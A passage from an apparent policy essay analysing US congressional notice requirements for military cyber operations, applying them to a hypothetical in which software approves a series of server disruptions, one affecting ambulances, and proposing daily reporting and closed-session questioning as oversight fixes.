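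- The US armed forces carry out the operation.
- They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in hostilities, or is in hostilities that it hasn't publicly acknowledged.
- The operation carries at least a medium risk of collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or actually causes medium or high collateral effects. The Secretary may also decide to report an operation that meets none of these tests.

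The section exempts covert action and exercises to which every affected country has consented.

Section 395 therefore doesn't cover an attack on an enemy country in a publicly acknowledged war, however many people it harms. Section 396 might cover it, because it has no exception for acknowledged wars. It requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved the capability for that use under international law.

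Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for conventional attacks. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation in 2021, but the new text still depends on whether an operation is intended to have a "cyber effect". The Pentagon could argue that quietly gaining access to a server has no such effect.

The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* and its statutory notes contain further duties.

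| What the Secretary must report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Cyber authorities that the president delegates to the Secretary | 15 days after the delegation |
| Concepts of operations that the Secretary approves under those authorities | 15 days after the approval |
| Military cyber activities in the previous quarter | A quarterly briefing |
| Named cyber effects operations in the previous year | 1 March |

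### Can one notice cover a class of approvals?

Section 395 doesn't specify how many actions make up one operation. If US forces ran the 72-hour server order in hostilities that the government had not acknowledged, the Pentagon might call the whole campaign one operation and send one notice after it ended at 06:00 on Thursday. That notice would be due by 06:00 on Saturday. If each disruption counted separately, the notice about server 7 would be due by 13:00 on Thursday, 41 hours earlier. Treating an open-ended order as one operation would be worse, because the 48-hour notice period might never begin.

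The section is better read as treating each operation separately, because it requires notice of "any" sensitive operation and defines such an operation as "an action". A notice sent on Monday, before the software had approved anything, would be a poor substitute for separate notices. The words "no later than" may allow early notice, but the section covers operations "conducted", and on Monday nobody could yet report what had happened.

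Assessing the class as a whole could also hide a sensitive case. If planners rated the 12 disruptions together as low risk, they might report none of them. Server 7 would still qualify because of its actual effects, but only if somebody learned about the ambulances and connected them to the attack.

The rule on concepts of operations already provides a form of notice for a class of actions. The notice covers the permitted activities, objectives, countries and relevant orders, but the rule doesn't expressly require the Secretary to disclose that software will approve the individual actions. The rule applies to concepts that the Secretary approves, so a task force commander's later delegation order might not trigger a new notice.

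A workable arrangement would combine the two. The Pentagon would tell the committees when a commander delegates a class of sensitive approvals to software, and include the limits, redlines and test results. It would then send a daily list of every reportable action from the previous 24 hours, which would meet the 48-hour limit without a separate letter for each action. Most of the list would come from the software's records, but a human would have to add any harm the software hadn't detected.

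Malik and colleagues propose that oversight committees receive notice within 72 hours after a government authorises an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. Legislators could then question the officials who reviewed the system in a closed session, since false testimony is harder to sustain than a misleading summary. They say they know of no direct test of this idea, and they find that at most one of the six oversight bodies they compared could lawfully receive such a notice today. The deadline is also slow for tactical work, because a notice sent at the last moment would reach the committees just as the server order expired, nearly two days after the attack on server 7.
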